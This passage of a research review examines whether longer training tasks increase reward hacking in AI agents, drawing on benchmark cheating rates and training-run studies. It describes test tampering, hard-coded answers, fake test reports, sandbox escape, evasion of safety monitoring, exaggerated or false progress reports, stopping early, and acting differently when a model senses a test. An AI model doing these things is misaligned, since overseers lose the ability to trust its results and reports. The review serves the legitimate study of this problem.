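| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the models that already cheated often, the extra calls are enough to explain the increase. These models may have been no more likely to cheat on any given call, and just had more calls in which to do it. Among the models that rarely cheated on standard versions, cheating rose by more than the extra calls explain, which suggests that they take shortcuts mainly when honest work becomes difficult. Those increases are based on few cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0 to 1.8% isn't statistically significant on its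 own, but 13 increases out of 13 would be very unlikely by chance.

The available exploits may have changed somewhat, because hard versions contain more decoy files, which Thaman elsewhere lists among the material that agents could misuse. Hard versions also add hidden checks, so cheating rose even though the grader examined the results more closely. Difficulty can therefore increase cheating without any fall in the checked share. How far this result extends is less clear, because even 23 calls is short compared with the hundreds of steps in long training tasks.

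The May 2026 study *Hack-Verifiable Environments* offers another way to separate length from difficulty. Its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, includes three puzzles with five levels of difficulty, each with a solution file the agent can find and a bug it can exploit. Tower of Hanoi, in which players move a stack of disks between pegs, gets harder as the number of disks rises from three to seven. The rules stay the same, but the shortest honest solution grows from 7 moves to 127. Wordle gets harder as the number of guesses falls from six to two, which makes an honest game shorter.

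In most combinations of model and game, the five models cheated more as difficulty increased. In Wordle, for example, a model with only two guesses looked for the answer on the computer before playing. So difficult tasks can encourage cheating even when they are short. But the researchers ran only ten attempts for each combination of model, game and difficulty level.

Length can also make a shortcut more valuable. The bug in Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one, which is normally illegal. This shortens the best solution from 7 moves to 5 with three disks, but from 127 to 13 with seven. Raising the stated stakes made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when told that their existence depended on winning than when told simply to win.

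Difficulty seems to matter for newer models and more realistic work too. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested eight coding models on 20 tasks from large programs such as Linux, after removing anything that would reveal the existing fixes. The models typically began with honest work and looked for the fix only when that stalled. Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between attempts at a task, and the two tasks on which no model looked for the fix were among those with the least variation. This measure picks out tasks that a model solves only some of the time, so it is of little use for studying hopeless tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran for comparison, made no clear attempt to find an existing fix on any of the 20 tasks, so difficulty doesn't make every model cheat.

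### Two DeepSeek models with different training

Two models in Thaman's benchmark provide some evidence of how training affects the tendency to cheat. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, but went straight to reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. V3 cheated in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, the highest rate of the 13 models.

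Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association, but not a clean test of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was also not trained on the example answers, and those answers may have discouraged cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a much smaller difference between V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a related model with more varied training. R1's rate of cheating was 56% higher than V3's across eight settings, whereas R1-Zero's was about 23 times V3's in Thaman's benchmark. The tests differ, so the training may not explain the whole contrast.

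Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared three other pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, and found increases between 32% and 170%. Across all four pairs, the average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The training included coding problems, so the models may have learned specific habits for them. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from rewarded cheating and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Neither study varied the length of the training tasks, so the results don't show that longer tasks would increase cheating further.

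The overall gap between V3 and R1-Zero is too large to be chance. Thaman's confidence intervals fit about 275 attempts per model, which would mean one or two flagged attempts for V3 and about 38 for R1-Zero. The breakdown by family is less reliable. It gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% in each of the four families, but with about 70 attempts per family, even one flagged attempt would be 1.4%, so those rates can't be simple fractions of the attempts the paper describes.

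Other developers' models show a mixed pattern, and newer and more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. OpenAI's reasoning models, which it trained with extensive reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, had cheating rates from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat at all on the standard versions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in 3.9% of attempts.

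All 13 models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports cheating scores between 11% and 78% for nine recent agents. Its tasks differ from Thaman's and contain deliberately placed, tempting opportunities to cheat, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

### An environment with fewer openings

Thaman also repeated the tasks in an environment that made cheating harder. It kept answer files away from the agent, protected the grading code, randomised file names or intermediate data, and verified the stages more strictly. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The starting rate is above the 4.6% average for standard versions, so this comparison probably used a different mix of tasks.)

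The stable success rate suggests that cheating did little to help agents get correct results. Some agents that would have cheated solved the task honestly instead, as o3 did in the log search once the index file was gone. Others would probably have failed either way, because the grader's hidden checks rejected fabricated results. The experiment mostly removed opportunities to cheat, so it doesn't show that the models became more honest.

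Each measure also helped on its own. Protecting the grading code and rejecting malformed output reduced cheating to 3.8%, restricting file access to 4.1%, verifying each stage to 4.4% and randomisation to 5.2%. Verifying each stage comes closest to increasing the share of work that is checked, and it removed about a third of the cheating. Restricting file access removed slightly more without checking any additional work. Developers can therefore reduce some kinds of cheating on long tasks even when checking more steps is impractical.

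### Cheating again in the same episode

Thaman's chain results can't show whether one shortcut leads to another, because they count a chain once however often the agent cheats in it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had three models each play 20 series of ten Wordle games, with a memory of the earlier games in the series and a file that contained the solution. The models often played several games before they first opened the file, but after that they almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated in this setup.

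The study calls this behaviour "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that once an agent has found the file, it knows where to look next time. Some series may also have taken a direction that made cheating likely from the start, and those series would contain both the first cheats and most of the later ones.

A controlled experiment, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), gives better evidence that earlier cheating itself makes later cheating more likely. Agents worked on two problems in a row. When they were given a record of an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% when the record was empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect depended on keeping the original conversation.

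Ordinary mistakes can spread through a conversation in a similar way. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that seeing failed attempts led them to make similar errors, which lowered performance by 10–20%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that a small model made fewer errors on long tasks when it could see only its most recent turns. That worked because the task didn't require older information, but many software projects do.

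If cheating spreads like this, agents could fake a larger share of a longer task even when the incentive at each step stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 1% of its opportunities to cheat until it first cheats, and 90% afterwards. On average, it takes about 5% of its opportunities in an episode with ten of them, and about 34% in an episode with 100.

Splitting a long task among fresh agents might help. In this example, starting a new agent after every ten opportunities would keep the average near 5%, as long as the new agents don't pick up the habit from their predecessors' notes.

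## What training runs show about cheating

Tests of finished models show when they cheat, but not how they learned to. Several groups have watched cheating develop during training. In the simplest case, the tasks were too short for their length to have caused the cheating.

### Cheating on very short tasks

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The model wrote a single answer to each problem, without tools or a chain of reasoning. In an earlier version of the experiment, answers were limited to 1,536 tokens, less than 1/400 of the length of the average episode in the larger Qwen run.

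The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not the loophole that let the model replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name. An answer earned 3 points for passing whichever version of the tests ran, and 0.5 for code that compiled.

Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in only 0.09% of its answers. Each update used 256 answers, so the model made about one attempt every four or five updates. Even so, in the earlier version of the experiment, cheating took over within 80 to 100 updates in every run. After training, 79% of the model's answers passed only the tests it had written itself. Some of its test functions returned without checking anything, and others printed the test values but never compared them with the right answers.

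A model can therefore learn to cheat without long tasks or a grader that leaves much of the work unchecked. The real tests covered the whole solution, but the model could switch them off. In another of the researchers' environments, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies, and the reward combined the number of facts, the proportion that were true and the overall quality. The grader scored accuracy directly, but the model still learned to add many false facts because the extra detail raised the reward more than the inaccuracy lowered it.

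Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the programming problems while keeping the same grader and loophole. The untrained model solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. Cheating eventually outnumbered correct answers in all ten runs on the hard set, but in only six of ten on the easy set. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The timing is stronger evidence that difficulty matters, since cheating began about 70 updates later on average with the easy set. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference, so easier problems seem to have prevented some of the cheating, not just delayed it.

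This is what the GRPO calculations predict. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Suppose one attempt cheats successfully and the other 15 are honest and succeed at the average rate. Ignoring the points for compiling, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 on the hard set and 1.0 on the easy set. Longer tasks should have the same effect, but Wong and colleagues changed the difficulty by using different problems and didn't vary their length.

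### Training choices that bring cheating forward

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs with two small Qwen3 models. Some runs had the same loophole, while in others an answer could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. The researchers recorded the first update in which at least half of the answers cheated.

In the runs with visible examples, many of the early programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and few cheated by storing answers. As training went on, the stored answers took over. One such program, meant to count the ways to colour a grid, contained the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for every other size.

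A higher rate of cheating before training didn't necessarily mean that cheating took over sooner. Allowing more attempts per problem could make it take over sooner, probably because the model was more likely to find a rare exploit. Cheating also took over earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when honest successes are too rare to compete with an exploit the model has already found.

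That finding makes it less certain that developers can reduce shortcuts by starting with short tasks. Gradually lengthening the tasks may raise honest success on the long ones, but it also leaves the tasks with the strongest incentive to cheat until the model has had many chances to find an exploit. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Deng and colleagues used a simulation, fitted to a few cheaper runs, to look for better orderings. In real training, the four they selected delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. The researchers varied model size, problem order, the number of attempts and the learning rate, but not task length.

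A model may also have learned to cheat before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* reports that models learned to cheat when a small fraction of cheating examples slipped into the solutions they were trained on. Such a model doesn't need to discover the exploit by chance, so having fewer episodes in long-task training would offer less protection.

### Flawed environments at Anthropic

A large developer trains models in many environments, each with tasks, a computer system for the model to work in and a grader. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what happened when the company produced environments faster than it could check them.

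In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments responsible and resumed training from a version of the model that hadn't learned these habits.

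By spring, the company's automated review was flagging more problems than staff could resolve. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

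The 10% includes broken tasks and incorrect settings as well as environments that rewarded cheating, so it isn't a cheating rate. But broken tasks can also encourage cheating, because when a task is impossible, only cheating can earn the reward. Anthropic says environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour in its models.

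These events support part of the argument about long tasks, since work grew faster than the capacity to check it. But the capacity that fell short was for reviewing environments, not for grading the steps of an episode. A developer that produced thousands of short environments could have the same problem. Anthropic doesn't report whether the flagged environments had longer tasks than the rest. In September, Anthropic repeated that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance, but that could be true at any task length.

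### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

To find out how such flaws can affect a model, Anthropic trained one comparable to its Opus models on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments. Monitoring had caught models cheating in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating.

The resulting model tried hard to get high scores, even by harmful means. In simulations, where another model supplied the results of its actions, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the original model and several released models, and none misbehaved as much.

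An accompanying research post, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), found that the model's cheating rate rose from 37% on ordinary tasks to 97% on impossible ones. This fits the earlier two-risk calculation. A task that is possible but much too long for the model could have the same effect if the model recognises that it can't finish.

The model's misbehaviour was limited in other ways. It showed little sign of seeking reward beyond the current episode, and when asked to judge its own cheating from the outside, it correctly identified the behaviour as cheating. An automated alignment audit rated it slightly better than the original model. Ordinary audits that contain few signs of a grader can therefore miss a reward-seeking model.

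Anthropic also found that training on environments designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking, though the August announcement gives no figures. According to the research post, a model's urge to satisfy a grader can override direct safety training. Neither result shows what would happen in an ordinary training run, because all 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas at most a modest fraction of a production mix would be. The experiment shows that flawed graders can produce a strongly reward-seeking model, but it didn't compare long tasks with short ones.

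### Effects beyond the training tasks

An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers first taught the model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training.

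Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained the models on programming problems with three known exploits. A program could make every comparison come out equal, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". When the prompt described the exploits but asked the model not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings.

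The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. The models that learned of the exploits from documents and then cheated had overall misalignment rates between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of that came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague, on which one model scored 65%. In two of the four models, the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't account for the whole effect in those models. The replication supports the original finding that cheating can have wider effects, but it doesn't show that cheating reliably has them.

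Golechha and colleagues also saw more consistent cheating, especially with their more capable models, after switching to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%. They made other changes as well, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Knowing about an exploit wasn't always enough for a model to use it, since the two OpenAI open models that learned of the exploits only from documents never started cheating during training.

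### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Cheating rates alone don't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model can repeat one trick without generally acting to satisfy its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped.

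The full study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), separates reward-seeking from such habits by changing what a model believes about its grader. For instance, Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers. They describe a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions, while users prefer loops.
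2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks. The difference in how often they use comprehensions shows whose preference has more influence.

The grader's preferences must conflict with the users' because a model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might conclude that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

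They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Later versions followed the grader more strongly when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The model's preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

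The researchers then made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
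| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty therefore depended mainly on its belief about the grader. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a log, gave a similar result.

Training a model to cheat also made its coding style depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the model's choice between comprehensions and loops shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. A shift of 86 points could mean, for example, that a model used comprehensions 93% of the time when it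 thought the grader liked them and 7% when it thought the grader preferred loops. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model that Redwood had trained in the same way. Its shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The o3 results complicate the argument about shortcuts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the same training and found that the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be scored or monitored, even in a test where the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same. Yet the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed across the training environments remained very low.

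Reward-seeking can therefore apparently grow without much rewarded cheating, perhaps partly because thinking about the grader also helps with honest work. A model that tries to predict what hidden tests cover may handle unusual inputs better, as the developer wants. Training would then favour thinking about the grader even on short tasks that are checked thoroughly. Another possibility is that some successful cheating went undetected.

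Højmark and colleagues' evidence comes from one training run, and they measured reward-seeking mostly on short, simple programming tasks. They compared different amounts of training, not different task lengths. Like the comparison of the two DeepSeek models, their study links reinforcement learning to the problem but doesn't show that longer tasks make it worse.

### The missing comparison

There seems to be no public breakdown of cheating during training by episode length. The figures that developers publish usually measure other things. For example, *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems when its prompt didn't discourage cheating. Those problems were part of an evaluation separate from the training environments.

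Even a breakdown by length would mix the effect of length with differences in difficulty and grading. A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same kind of task with the same grader, varying only the length. Researchers could join programming exercises into chains, as Motwani and colleagues did with maths questions, and leave the same loophole in every version. They would train one group of models on single exercises and another on chains of ten.

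A third group would help to show why any difference arises. In one set of long chains, the grader would run the same total number of tests as for a single exercise, so it would check a smaller share of the work. In the other, it would run a full set of tests on every exercise. If cheating increased only in the first set, the smaller share of checked work would be the likely cause. If it increased equally in both, the lower chance of honest success would be a better explanation. Researchers could check this explanation by using easier exercises in the long chains, so that honest attempts succeeded as often as they do on the single exercises.

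The researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same amount of training. Models on long chains would get fewer updates if the number of tokens were equal, but if the number of updates were equal, they would take many more actions and have more chances to find the loophole. Reporting both comparisons would keep readers from mistaking extra practice for an effect of length. After training, all the models should attempt the same short and long tasks. Otherwise, a model trained on long chains might cheat more only because its own tasks offered more opportunities. The researchers could also use the method from the o3 study to measure whether the models had become more reward-seeking or had only learned the one exploit.

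If 60% of runs on short tasks led to cheating and 90% of runs on long ones did, such an experiment would need about 32 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU hours, or 28 hours each. If runs on chains of ten took ten times as long, three groups of 32 runs would take about 19,000 GPU hours. A well-funded research group working with small models could afford that, but larger models might find and exploit loopholes differently.

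## Cheating in released models as training tasks have lengthened

Developers train models on longer tasks as the models become able to finish them. The argument about shortcuts also implies that newer models should cheat more than older ones, if training on longer tasks widens the reward gap and nothing offsets it.

### Reports from 2025 to mid-2026

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's setup. The models seemed to understand what users wanted, since they disavowed cheating when asked about it. Rogero reproduces METR's results for an optimisation task with five versions of the prompt. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably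 intended, and 70% with each of the other two. These differences may be due to chance, since the rates are all multiples of 5% and so could come from only 20 attempts per prompt, but none of the prompts came close to stopping the cheating.

High rates of cheating continued into 2026. According to Rogero, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a software benchmark. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on METR's time-horizon tasks, and METR did not treat the results as a robust measure of the model's ability. These reports show that cheating persisted, but not whether it became more common, because the 80% figures come from different tasks.

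The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models the same cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models didn't do so more often. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points if the runs are independent, so the three GPT models show no clear trend. AISI concluded that training methods, including alignment training, strongly affect how often a model cheats.

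Cheating rates from different tests are a poor basis for a trend. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. So a fourfold difference between two evaluations could come from prompt wording alone.

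### Greenblatt's observations on large tasks

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in April 2026 that the worst behaviour occurs on tasks that ordinary tests rarely include. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in long unsupervised runs. The models exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early, mainly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check. He expected these problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with the model on typical software tasks.

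In one case, several agents had worked separately on raising the same score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to merge their approaches and explain the differences. One approach got its high score by blatantly cheating. The merging agent said so as soon as he asked, but not before, and by then he had wasted time combining and tuning the results.

Greenblatt's most direct evidence about length is that models stopped large tasks early. Opus 4.5 often declared a large task finished just before it reached its context limit, the most text it could take into account at once, which was 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 had a limit of a million tokens and tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had followed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't.

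He suspects that training rewarded finishing early, perhaps because long episodes were penalized or failed when they ran past the limit. He also suspects that, on hard-to-check tasks, training rewarded skipping the parts most likely to produce an obvious failure. Both guesses fit the earlier calculation, in which an agent with a limited budget gains by skipping work that can't affect its score.

This is one experienced user's account, and he didn't run controlled comparisons. He saw much more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, which fits the prediction, but he had also started giving the models tasks that make cheating more likely. On some of these tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. He also couldn't always tell whether a model was cutting corners or lacked the ability.

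Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that, within a year, these problems would be greatly reduced on tasks as hard for the models available then as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

### Failures in runs lasting many hours

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

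In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. In another, it had instructions to share a result only inside the company, although the benchmark's instructions asked for publication. It spent an hour finding a way to publish the result externally. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. Training this model to remember them helped it stay aligned for longer.

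This is the closest public case to what the argument predicts, because a developer trained a model for longer work and new kinds of misbehaviour appeared. But OpenAI cites persistence and forgotten instructions as causes, and neither requires a grader that rewarded shortcuts. A persistent model makes more attempts, so it is more likely to try something forbidden. A model that has forgotten a rule can break it while trying to do what the user asked. OpenAI also didn't publish failure rates for this model and its predecessors on the same tasks, so the size of the change is unknown.

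Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness in pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. None of its earlier tests had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

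The incidents show that serious failures can occur in long runs, but without a comparison with shorter runs, they don't show that length caused them. Anthropic's investigation also gives some evidence that training did not strengthen the behaviour. Biased reasoning appeared in training episodes but didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, and it has generally declined across the company's released models.

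Anthropic then simulated the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. That model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate may not apply to real systems.

OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend on a similar test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

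### Lower rates in late 2026

By December 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheated on an independent set of ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It has run the tracker's reward hacking benchmark, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for several models released before the newest ones.

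| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A grader that checked only the free space would miss this.

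The rates fell between generations at two companies. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate. That comparison may partly reflect model size, because Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models. The results are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

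Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so they stay out of training data. It funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The highest rate in the table is almost 80 times the lowest. All four companies presumably train agents on long tasks, so task length is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller test in November that used honeypots, tasks that contain a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and Opus 5.5, the next lowest, cheated in about 30%. Gray Swan found no difference between the two models, so the apparent improvement depends heavily on the test.

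peralice then took one honeypot and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it had gone only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and chose this line because it was the most revealing change in earlier experiments. The effect may therefore be smaller on other tasks.

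### What could explain the lower rates

Developers may have made their models more honest by fixing flawed training environments, as Anthropic did in spring 2026, and by adding more alignment training. Anthropic found that adding alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. This is direct evidence that such training can change behaviour, though the test did not measure cheating in general.

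Better recognition of tests could also lower the rates. Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised the honeypot without being told in 46% of runs, and cheated in 7% of those and 57% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 34%, as peralice measured, but it would be as likely to cheat as Fable 5.1 whenever it didn't suspect a test. The 46% is invented, but the example shows that recognition alone could account for the difference between the two models on this task.

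cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Fable 5.2. Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so the rise doesn't show how much cheating the audits missed.

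A reward-seeking model would probably respond to signs that someone is measuring its behaviour, much as the late version of o3 became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But a model unsure of the rules might also read the added line as an instruction not to take shortcuts. Telling the model that shortcuts aren't allowed, without mentioning a benchmark, could help separate these explanations. If cheating fell just as far, recognition of the test would be a less likely cause.

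Models may also have moved to shortcuts that tests are less likely to count. When peralice first skimmed the runs in which a grader had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers used in its code, which hid a material difference in what the solution did. On another programming task, which had a flawed speed test, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the timed section and tailored its code to the test cases. peralice concluded that the model lied, exaggerated and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

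If subtle cheating is common, measured rates will be too low. AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

More than one of these explanations may be right. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of its runs on most of the honeypots, so it probably does cheat less when the opportunity is obvious. But the results on weak graders suggest that the improvement doesn't extend to every kind of shortcut. The effect of a single line in the prompt also makes it risky to assume that cheating in ordinary use has fallen by two-thirds.

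### Why the trend can't isolate task length

The late-2026 results count against the simplest form of the prediction, but they don't show that longer training tasks have no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that longer tasks alone would double a model's cheating rate from 20% to 40%, and that better environments and alignment training then removed three-quarters of the cheating. The new model's rate would be 10%, half its predecessor's, even though longer tasks had increased cheating.

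Fixed tests also become easier as models improve. The time horizons METR measures have lengthened so much since early 2025 that a task that was once hard for the best models may now be routine. Models tend to cheat more when a task is hard to do honestly, so a new model could cheat less on an old test because the tasks are now easy for it. It could still cheat as often as its predecessors when given tasks near the limit of its ability.

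Greenblatt makes this objection to Anthropic's reports of improving alignment. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks that it completes honestly at about the same rate, say half the time. The newer model would then get harder tasks, which would probably also be longer, so researchers would need to vary length and difficulty separately.

Developers also choose which training methods to keep partly by how the finished models behave. Greenblatt points out that this favours models that exploit graders during training but don't cheat in ordinary use. Cheating in released models could then fall while the reward gap in training stayed the same or grew. To detect this, a developer would have to compare cheating in training with cheating in later use across several models whose training tasks differed in length.

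## Checking more of the work during training

Developers can reduce cheating without grading more steps, for instance by hardening environments, as Thaman did, or by repairing flawed ones, as Anthropic did. But neither measure would show whether the database agent ran its ten power-failure trials, so a grader would still have to look at the trials.

### Judging short steps instead of long results

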